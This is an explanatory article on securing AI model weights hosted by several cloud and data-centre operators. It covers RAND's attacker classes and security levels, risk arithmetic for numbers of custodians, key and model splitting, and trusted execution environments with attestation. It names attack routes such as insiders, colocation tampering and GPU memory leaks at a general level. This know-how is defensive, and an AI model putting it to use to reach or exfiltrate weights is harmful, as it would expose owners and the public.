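# Securing AI model weights held by several cloud and data-centre operators, and what classified government computing offers

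## Why running a model puts its weights in the operator's hands

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of these weights and an architecture, which specifies the very long series of multiplications and additions that use them. Running the finished model is called inference. The computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights, and turns the result into more text. Because the weights contain what the model has learned, anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker.

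Companies that keep their weights secret often serve their models from data centres owned by other firms. The company that trained the model is the model owner, and the cloud or data-centre company that runs the machines is the operator. The owner wants to hide the weights from everyone else, including the operator, but the operator's chips have to use the weights in their calculations to run the model. Most of the difficulty in securing weights on rented or shared infrastructure comes from this conflict.

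### How large the weights are, and why theft is final

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, put the largest models of the time at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if each is stored in one byte, or two terabytes at two bytes each. A terabyte fits on a portable disk. Sending it takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second.

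The size of the weight files therefore helps the defender somewhat. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, notes that such large files are easier to monitor, and harder to take out unnoticed, than a few lines of source code or an idea in an engineer's head.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without paying to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, the thief needs only computing power and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry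 group working on defences against the most capable states, pointed out in a talk (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*) that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training. The owner can't monitor or ban the thief, since it applies those controls on its own service.

The owner also cannot revoke copied weights the way it can change a stolen password. It can train a new model, but the old one keeps working for whoever copied it, and its value to them declines only as better models appear. RAND counted one leading model that had leaked irreversibly by 2024, and arguably a second, citing press reports about Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

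### From encrypted storage to the chip

While a model is not running, its weights can be stored on disk as an encrypted file that is useless without its key. The key can be kept in a key management system, a guarded service that gives keys to approved machines. To run the model, a server fetches the file over the data-centre network, normally through an encrypted connection, and reads it into host memory, the working memory attached to the server's main processor. The server then ordinarily obtains the key and decrypts the weights. The processor passes them to the accelerators, the GPUs or similar chips that do the model's arithmetic, each of which has its own fast memory.

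A terabyte of weights usually has to be split across several accelerators. If each accelerator had 100 gigabytes of memory, the model in the example would need at least ten just to hold its weights, and the operator would link the chips with fast connections so that they could share the work. The weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the model is in service, because the chips use them to produce every token.

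On an ordinary server, the decrypted weights are held in host memory and accelerator memory and travel over the link between the two. Whoever controls the machine can get at them there. The operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs, and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can read the memory of the virtual machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point to the accelerator's debugging and measuring features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, which someone could use to bypass its isolation. In a rented data centre, the operator owns the hypervisor, the hardware and the building.

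Stronger encryption of the weights file doesn't keep the weights from the operator when the model runs. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, has entries for encrypting deployed models' weights on disk and over the network, but none for encrypting them during use. The owner can keep the key on its own premises and release it only when a server requests it, which lets the owner log and refuse requests. But once an ordinary server has the key, the operator's machine has the weights.

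The chip must have the weights in unencrypted form because the basic step of inference, repeated on an enormous scale, is a weighted sum that needs the true value of each weight. Suppose a tiny model has the weights 0.5 and −2 and receives the inputs 6 and 1. The result is 0.5 × 6 + (−2) × 1 = 1. A conventional cipher turns the two weights into what look like random numbers, say 8,131 and 27, and deliberately destroys every arithmetical relation between the originals. A sum computed with the encrypted weights is unrelated to the correct result, and decrypting it afterwards won't fix it.

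Homomorphic encryption is an exception. It lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. In principle, an operator could run a model this way without ever seeing a weight. But the method is slow and takes a lot of memory. An encrypted number is far larger than the original, a single multiplication becomes a long calculation on large mathematical objects, and each step adds a little noise, which the machine must periodically reduce before it corrupts the answer. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that such methods had not matured enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, and treated full decryption as a requirement.

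If that judgement is right, the practical question is where in the machine the weights are decrypted and who can see inside. Confidential computing, the main attempt to address this, processes data in hardware-isolated environments designed to shut out even the operating system.

### Three parties and two ways of hosting

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe inference as an arrangement between three parties. The model owner has the weights and architecture, the user supplies the input and receives the output, and the service provider, here the operator, supplies the machines. The owner does not want to have to trust the other two with the weights, and users do not want to have to trust the other parties with their data. The operator benefits from being unable to see either, because it can then assure both customers that it has not looked. However, protecting the user's data and protecting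 the weights are separate engineering problems, and a service advertised as "confidential" inference may protect only the user's text.

Hosting comes in two main forms. The model owner can rent virtual machines, accelerators, storage and networks and build its own service on them. Alternatively, the cloud company can offer the model to customers as its own service. Customers then send their requests to the cloud and may never interact with the model owner's systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon Bedrock on Amazon Web Services, Vertex AI on Google Cloud, and Microsoft's Azure AI services as examples of such platforms.

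The two forms differ in who controls the software. An owner that rents machines can choose the operating system and the serving program, and it can decline to install the operator's control programs inside its virtual machines. This removes one route to the weights, but the operator still has the control plane, the administration interfaces through which someone can shut down, copy or reconfigure a machine, including its security settings. When the cloud sells the model as its own service, the owner may hand over more of the serving system and then depends more on the operator's internal rules. Under either contract, the accelerators that hold the weights are in the operator's building.

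A custodian here is any organisation whose premises or machines hold a usable copy of the weights. The model owner is normally a custodian too. If it serves the model from its own data centre, rents machines from one cloud company and lets two others sell the model, there are four custodians. Each may hold many copies, because a popular model runs on many groups of accelerators at once. Backups are also copies, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can expose weights that are well guarded during inference.

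An operator can protect weights as well as endanger them. RAND observes that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and for its lowest security level, it advises them to rely on existing products instead of inventing their own. A young AI company may well guard its weights worse than a large cloud company would. But even a competent operator brings its own staff along with its defences, and the owner cannot inspect either very closely.

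### RAND's attackers and security levels

Who might try to take the weights matters as much as where they are kept. For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct method that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. Some are familiar to any office, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate, tampering with equipment before delivery, or reading secrets from the electromagnetic signals that hardware gives off. The physical attacks include armed break-ins and military takeover.

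Many of these methods work at least as well through an operator as through the model owner. RAND's list of attack vectors includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, vendors with access to information, and physical access to devices in other locations. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview indirectly, through access that the company had given to an outside contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models. The group used the model but, as far as is known, did not steal its weights.

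RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a corresponding security level, SL1 to SL5, defined by the attacks that a system at that level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, reproduces both scales and extends them from weights to research ideas.

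| Attacker class | Effort behind one operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
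| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders, people with legitimate access to a system, in class OC3 even though they may have little money or technical skill. It does so because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate. People disagree about whether an operator's employees count as insiders in this sense, and the answer greatly affects what companies are promising when they commit to meeting SL3.

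The scheme's scores come from experts whom RAND asked to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic defences. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for a state attacker, so a company that thinks only of criminals may never have prepared for them. RAND also stresses that strength against one category of attack does not make up for weakness against another, so an operator with excellent software security can still be vulnerable to a technician who takes a bribe.

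For each level, RAND drew up a benchmark, a list of measures that a system would probably need. Even at SL2, the owner should gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, which is harder when several operators serve the model. The SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing, when available, and four independent layers of security. The SL5 benchmark includes eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except for production use. That exception is a large one because production use includes inference for customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, that serving models at that level needed more research, and that the full set of measures would probably take help from the national security community. A year later, Thiergart was still asking whether inference could continue at SL5.

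RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance regime, so a claim to meet SL3 is not a certification. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Where the leading companies stand

Public estimates have risen slowly since then, but remain below the levels meant to stop state attackers. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. An undated post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports Google DeepMind's claim that it has implemented SL2 and finds the claim credible. By 2026, the essay on internal models put the leading companies at broadly SL3. It noted that Anthropic had adopted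 some measures from SL4, including letting machines run only approved programs and limiting outgoing data, though the network enforces those limits and SL4 calls for hardware to do so.

The latest estimate comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to one account of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A second account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), places them below SL3. Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

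That objection to the precision of the grade is fair, because anonymous sources are a weak basis for separating "at" from "just below". It does less to weaken the broader finding. Faisal also reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no leading developer met that standard. The reported grades also cover each company as a whole, so they do not distinguish the copies a company holds itself from those on an operator's machines, which may be better or worse guarded.

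## Reasoning about how many custodians are too many

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the custodian that guards it worst, so each additional custodian gives the thief another place to try. The number of custodians has been growing. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed the weights of its proprietary models only to its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, reports that by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three major cloud providers.

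No published standard or study appears to set a maximum number of custodians. RAND's SL3 benchmark comes closest, calling for a "small number" of centrally managed locations and a number of copies approved in advance, but it gives no figure for either. An American rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could store weights and required them to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but it did not limit the number of custodians. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe the rule as effectively dead in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*.

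Without a published limit on the number of custodians, an owner can still treat the question as a risk calculation, which at least shows what the answer depends on. The probabilities below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that each of n custodians has the same probability p of losing the weights to a thief in a given year, and that a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely. Each custodian gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

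1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, three custodians give a total risk of 3.0% and ten give 9.6%. An owner willing to accept a 5% risk each year could have five custodians, at 4.9%, but a sixth would bring the total to 5.9%. The owner normally holds a copy too, so the five would be the owner and four operators.

The number of custodians allowed changes quickly with p. At 0.5%, the same 5% budget allows ten custodians, and at 2% it allows two. Above 5%, even the owner alone is over budget. There is little evidence about which value of p is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It treats leaks separately, and the one or two leaks that RAND counted are too few to estimate a rate.

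A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If p were 9.5%, there would still be a 5% chance that ten custodians would all go three years without a theft, so thirty safe custodian-years can't rule out a risk of that size by the usual statistical standard. A careful thief may also go undetected.

How many custodians are too many depends heavily on who is attacking. If a leading intelligence service had a 50% chance of breaching each custodian, using three custodians instead of one would raise the overall risk from 50% to 88%. Even one custodian would then exceed the risk budget, and the owner would gain more from strengthening its custodians than from dropping some of them. The number matters most when each custodian is already fairly well guarded. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks protection against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in AI security,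 and proposes hardware that would enforce custody of the weights. Such hardware could lower p at every custodian, but a flaw in it could expose them all.

The risk also builds up over time. If each of three custodians has a 1% chance of being compromised each year, the chance that at least one is compromised over five years is 14%. An owner can limit this risk by withdrawing old models from its operators, provided the operators actually delete the files.

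### Flaws that all custodians share

The assumption that thefts are independent is probably the least realistic one here. Operators buy many of the same processors and run much of the same software, and the model owner may give all of them the same serving program. RAND notes that attackers invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used software because each flaw, once found, can be used against many targets with little effort. Its example is OpenSSL, a widely used internet encryption library, which had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. Most such flaws would not by themselves expose any weights, so the figure cannot be converted into a probability of theft, but it suggests that the shared risk is well above zero. Researchers have also found flaws in the hardware that confidential computing relies on.

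Let q be the yearly probability that someone exploits a shared flaw to take the weights. The total becomes:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

| Custodians | Total risk with p = 1% and no shared flaw | Total risk with p = 1% and q = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 11.4% |

On these inputs, the 5% budget now allows three custodians, the owner and two operators. A company that kept its own copy and used three cloud operators would exceed it.

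A shared flaw also limits how much the owner can reduce the risk by using fewer custodians. Going from ten custodians to one cuts the total from 11.4% to 3.0%, but most of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw, which the owner has to address in some other way. If q alone is above 5%, no number of custodians is acceptable.

Choosing operators with different equipment makes theft more likely, even though it prevents a single flaw from exposing every copy. The thief needs only one copy, so a serious flaw in any of the equipment could be enough. If three custodians use three families of chip, each with its own independent 2% risk of such a flaw, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 8.7%. Different equipment does help to keep the service running, because some operators would be unaffected when one type of chip had to be taken out of use.

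### When one custodian is weaker than the rest

Custodians also differ in quality. If their individual risks are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the total without a shared flaw is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Two custodians can be riskier than ten. If ten custodians each carry a 0.5% risk, the total risk is 4.9%, but if one of two custodians carries a 0.5% risk and the other 5%, the total is 5.5%.

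elsiejang1 makes a similar point by writing that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. This is a good rule of thumb but slightly too strong, because the better custodians still add something. With four custodians at 0.5% and a fifth at 5%, the total is 6.9%. Dropping the weak one brings it down to 2.0%, while dropping a strong one only brings it down to 6.4%.

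The weak copy could be a training checkpoint that the model owner has forgotten, rather than a copy held by an operator. RAND's examples of poorly guarded extra copies come from ordinary data breaches. In one, a thief stole a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which contained personal records of 17.5 million people. In another, attackers who breached Uber found user data in backups kept outside the company's main, better-guarded systems.

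These formulas also treat every custodian as if it faced its own attackers. A state that could make only one serious attempt would choose the weakest target, so the total risk would be close to that custodian's p. Adding another custodian as secure as the best one would hardly change it. If the attacker could try several custodians in turn, the risk would be closer to what the formulas give. Since RAND's highest class of operation involves up to a thousand people working for several years, it seems safer to plan for an attacker who can make several attempts.

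### What a count of organisations leaves out

A custodian's own risk depends partly on how many people there can reach the weights, and the basic formula applies to those people as it does to custodians. If each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else in, 100 people create an annual risk of 1.0% and 1,000 create an annual risk of 9.5%. One operator with 1,000 people who have access is then as risky as ten operators with 100 each.

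RAND's SL3 benchmark lets at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Up to 100 more may run their own programs on the weights through a connection that lets out very little data. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. RAND wrote the caps for AI companies, so an owner with several operators has to decide whether the operators' administrators count towards them.

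The number of sites can grow without adding any operators. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) began to offer Claude inside customers' own data centres through its AI Factories product. The customer provides the space and power, while AWS installs and runs the machines, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank and the oil company Petrobras among the organisations looking to use the service. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the models on offer include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable in a limited number of regions. OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

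If twenty customers sign up, Anthropic still has one operator for all of them, but its weights are in twenty more buildings that belong to someone else, and each customer becomes a custodian too. Amazon states that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic and that its hardware gives operators no access to the chips' contents. If that protection works as described, p at each site may be low. But all the sites would rely on the same protection, so q would make up more of the total risk.

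Many operators also share their buildings. In colocation, several companies lease racks of servers in one data centre and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman say colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. They argue that a neighbouring tenant, or one of the short-term contractors who routinely swap servers, could plant a surveillance device or replace a component with an altered one. Landlords rarely advertise who else is renting. With vacancy rates near zero, companies take the space they can find, often in Southeast Asia, where Chinese technology firms are also expanding. Shah and Feldman consider tampering much easier abroad, away from American oversight.

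Their essay bases its argument on opportunity and describes no case in which a tenant stole weights. It gives a reason to assume a higher p for shared and foreign sites, but doesn't indicate how much higher. Sharing the machine itself is a better-documented danger. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program read another program's data from GPU memory. At SL3, RAND rules out sharing machines with other organisations, and at SL4 it requires at least a separate room.

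A site abroad may also answer to more than one government, because both the country where it stands and the country where its operator has its headquarters can claim authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information. American companies operated 18% of the projects, or 48% when weighted by investment, which was used as a rough measure of computing capacity. These shares are first estimates because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

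The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to comply with government requests for data wherever it is stored. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, agreements between countries and whether the company cooperates. Still, each additional government with a claim might try to compel access to the weights, even at a site where the operator's staff are trustworthy.

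Finally, custodians use different chips, and some protect the data on them better than others. elsiejang1 found from public documents that Anthropic used Nvidia's GPUs as well as Google's and Amazon's own accelerators, but that only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself. An owner could keep its most sensitive model on the best-protected hardware, but this gets harder as it uses more kinds of hardware.

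### Splitting the key or the model

An owner who wants to use several operators without letting any of them have everything might split the decryption key. In the simplest version, the owner picks a random number as the first share and chooses the second so that the two add up to the key. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The shares could be 9 and 8, which add up to 17 and give 7 once the tens digit is dropped. Someone who has only the 9 learns nothing about the key, because the other share, and therefore the key, could be any digit. Other schemes produce three shares, any two of which rebuild the key, so the owner can lose one share and still recover the key.

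Splitting the key works well for stored weights. A backup site that has the encrypted file and one share does not have a usable copy, so it is not a custodian. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of stealing each of two shares, the chance of getting both is 0.01%. But any machine that serves the model has to combine the shares, and on an ordinary server, splitting the key then gives no extra protection against the operator.

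The owner could instead split the model between operators. A language model passes numbers through a long sequence of layers, each with its own weights, so one operator could run the first half and send the intermediate results to another, which would run the second half. A thief would have to steal from both to get the complete model. With k operators holding one part each, the chance of losing the complete model to independent thefts is p^k. For two operators at 1%, that is 0.01%, compared with 2.0% if each held a full copy. A shared flaw would undo most of the benefit, because with q at 2% the split model's total risk is also about 2.0%.

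Splitting a model's layers between two operators slows it down. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers before the next can begin. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the two operators are 1,000 kilometres apart, every token needs a round trip of at least 10 milliseconds. That adds five seconds to a 500-token answer. At 50 kilometres the delay falls to a quarter of a second, which may be tolerable, but then both halves are in the same region and probably the same jurisdiction.

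Availability also suffers, since the service stops when either operator does. If each is down for about nine hours a year at unrelated times, users lose nearly eighteen hours of service. The owner can reduce this downtime by storing a second copy of each half with two more operators. A thief then needs either copy of the first half and either copy of the second. The chance of getting both halves is still only 0.04%, but the owner has four operators to supervise.

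It is also unclear how useful half a model would be to a thief. RAND warns that 25% of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The warning concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialist sub-networks and use only some of them for each token, so it may not apply to a model split between layers. However, a thief with the first half could try to train a replacement for the second using the model's public answers. This should cost less than training a whole model, though it is unclear how much less. Splitting layers looks like a real obstacle to theft, but an owner would be unwise to treat p^k as the full risk.

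### The case for few copies and the case for several

RAND's main reason for centralising copies is that many other controls depend on it. An owner that has lost track of a copy can't monitor access to it or check that every machine with the weights is running approved software. At SL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new full copy. Any supplier whose staff could reach the weights must have security as good as the AI company's own. Each additional operator therefore adds another supplier whose security must be examined, and another site whose outgoing data must fit under any cap on the total leaving the system.

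The same benchmark states that no third-party service should have access to the weights, which taken literally would forbid ordinary cloud inference. But RAND also allows storage with a cloud provider on a network dedicated to sensitive data, so it evidently does not mean to exclude every operator. At SL4 it accepts several protected setups, each with its own copy and ranging in size from a single device to a data centre. It suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements, though a more specialised service might. RAND is therefore stricter about how custodians protect each copy than about the number of custodians.

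The strongest practical argument for several custodians is capacity. Amazon says surging demand is constraining computing power for AI, and that some customers already have spare buildings and electricity. Others must keep certain data on their own premises, often because of national law, and can't use a model that runs only in a distant cloud. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, also says that inference has to spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and many locations. It adds that the weights don't change over millions of requests, so the same file is worth stealing for as long as the model is in service.

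Continuity is a good reason to add a second operator but a poor reason to add a tenth. Suppose each operator has a 1% chance per year of a failure or dispute that ends its service. An owner with one operator has a 1% chance of losing all service in a given year, but with two independent operators, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.01%. Adding a third reduces this already tiny risk further but raises the risk of theft by almost a percentage point. However, the second operator must have enough spare machines to take over, which is hard to arrange when capacity is short.

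Using several operators also gives each one less leverage over the owner of the weights. An owner with a single host is in a weak position if that host raises its prices or threatens to end the contract. Governments could also use this dependence. Richardson and colleagues discuss proposals for data-centre operators to enforce regulations on AI companies. Such enforcement would be easier if only one operator held the model, which some people would consider an advantage.

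An owner doesn't need many custodians for leverage or continuity, and it can meet some of its need for capacity by taking more machines from the operators it already has. The remaining reasons to add custodians are customers who need the model in a particular place and demand that the existing operators cannot satisfy. In these cases, the owner can compare the benefit of each new custodian with the risk it adds, which is the newcomer's own p multiplied by the chance that no theft would occur without it. If the existing custodians' total risk is 3% and the newcomer's p is 1%, the increase is 0.97 percentage points. For an owner that would lose $10 billion from a theft, that is an expected cost of $97 million a year, which it can compare with the extra revenue.

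A company that makes this comparison will probably leave out part of the loss. RAND stresses that the security of advanced models may affect the public as well as the firms that own them. If the company counts only the $10 billion, it will accept more custodians than the people at risk from a stolen model would choose.

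## How confidential computing is designed to keep weights from the operator

Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. If this works, an operator that stores the encrypted weights and owns every machine that uses them still cannot make a usable copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic design for an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the storage and the network. That attacker could be the operator itself or someone who has broken into its systems. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definitions they use, aims to make attacks on a running TEE no longer "economically or logically viable", which is a more modest goal than making them impossible. Whether an attack is viable depends on the attacker, since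 a theft that makes no sense for a criminal group may still be worthwhile for a state.

### Isolation, measured boot and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can enclose a single program, as Intel's older SGX does, or an entire virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks the operating system and the hypervisor from reading it, so an administrator who dumps the host's memory gets only encrypted data from the TEE. The processor also disables debugging tools that could pause the program or trace its steps. Hardware has to enforce these rules because whoever controls the operating system could bypass software-only protections.

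Isolation would not help if the operator could start a malicious program inside the TEE and then wait for the weights to arrive. The owner therefore needs to know what is running there before it sends the key. Measured boot provides this record. As the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. A security chip called a trusted platform module, or the processor itself, combines the hashes by a rule such as:

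new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to this value but cannot reset it, so a program cannot erase the evidence of what started before it. Replacing one driver, or loading the same components in a different order, changes the final value.

An attestation is a document containing these measurements, signed by the hardware. The chip maker's certificates show that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. In Intel's TDX, for example, the virtual machine obtains a report of its measurements, and a separate Intel-designed enclave on the same host signs it (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). Anyone who receives the signed report can check the signature against Intel's certificates and compare the measurements with the expected ones. But a thief who extracts a signing key from the hardware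 can produce valid attestations for a machine with no protection.

### One deployment, step by step

Suppose an owner wants to serve a one-terabyte model from an operator's data centre. The two companies first agree on the program that will run inside the TEE. This program, the loader, decrypts the weights, loads them into the accelerators and passes requests to the model. It must not contain any secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Both companies review the loader's source code, the owner to make sure that it cannot leak the weights, and the operator to make sure that it cannot leak the data of the operator's customers.

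They also need to know that the compiled program matches the code they reviewed. If the build process is reproducible, each company can compile the program separately and get exactly the same file. Otherwise, whoever compiles it could add hidden code that leaks the weights. The measurements of the agreed program go on the owner's list of approved software. A well-designed loader can serve many different models, so this list need not change often.

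The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays inside a key service. This way, the owner does not have to send the full terabyte of weights to the key service. The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key can both be kept in the operator's ordinary storage.

When the operator's machine boots, the hardware measures the software and the loader starts inside the TEE. The loader creates a temporary public-private key pair, and the hardware includes the public key in the signed attestation. The loader then sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service over an encrypted connection that passes through the operator's software.

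The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the measurements are on the approved list. It should also require the attestation to include a fresh random challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If these checks pass, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the TEE's temporary public key and sends it back. The operator can copy this reply but cannot decrypt it, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE. The loader decrypts the reply to get the data key, then uses that key to decrypt the weights.

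If the accelerator has its own TEE, it needs checking too. Schambach and colleagues describe the procedure for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Software in the protected virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and its own measurements. The software verifies the signature against Nvidia's certificates, checks with Nvidia that none of them have been revoked, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values. In their system, EnclaveX, the key service releases nothing until the virtual machine, the GPU and the AI application have all passed.

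### Where to keep the key

The easiest place for the key service is the operator's cloud, in an account that belongs to the model owner. Cloud key services often have built-in support for checking attestations. But the operator runs the service, so it could bypass the policy that restricts decryption to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this undermines the goal of hiding the weights from the operator. This setup also creates an easier target than the TEE, because a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account could edit the policy to give themselves access and decrypt the file directly from storage.

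The owner can instead run the key service on its own machines or with another cloud company, where the operator has no access to it. One key service can handle requests from several operators. But the owner then has to build a secure key service and check attestations correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider challenging engineering. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This should be practical for a few machines that rarely restart, but less so for a deployment that adds and removes servers all day.

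The remaining option is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. This is hard with some current TEEs because they have no permanent storage. A key kept only in memory disappears when the TEE shuts down, so at least one TEE has to stay on all the time.

RAND's conditions for using TEEs at SL4 and SL5, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, effectively require this last option. The weights' encryption key must be generated and stored inside the TEE. The TEE must also have protections against physical attacks, and its code must be specified in advance, audited and signed. The audit must confirm that the code does not leak the weights and uses them directly only where the AI workload requires it.

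The deployment described above could meet the condition on code, but it would fail the condition on keys because its key comes from outside. It might meet the physical condition, depending on the chips, but researchers have broken several current TEEs with physical attacks. An owner therefore can't reach SL4 just by turning on a cloud company's confidential computing option.

Even a perfect TEE at the operator's site does not protect the copies on the owner's own systems. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights from its own staff too. It could harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights after preparing the encrypted copy, or it could train the model inside a TEE from the start. Destroying the unencrypted copy makes losing the key much more serious, so the owner would need a reliable backup of the key,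 protected as well as the original.

### Bringing the accelerator inside

The accelerators are physically separate from the main processor (CPU), so a TEE on the CPU is not enough by itself. The weights must stay hidden on their way to the accelerator and be protected once they arrive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to do this, which differ in what the owner has to trust.

In the simplest arrangement for the owner, the accelerator has its own complete TEE and receives the key directly. The CPU only forwards encrypted data, so the owner doesn't need to trust the CPU or its software. Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, works this way. The accelerator must also restrict which programs it accepts, because an untrusted host could otherwise send it one that copied the weights out.

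Alternatively, the CPU and the accelerator can each have a TEE. The CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. Schambach and colleagues explain that on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the two TEEs establish a shared key and exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer", a staging area in unprotected memory. The operator can read the buffer but can't decrypt the data in it. This arrangement works with existing chips, but the owner has to trust the CPU maker, the accelerator maker and the software inside the CPU's TEE.

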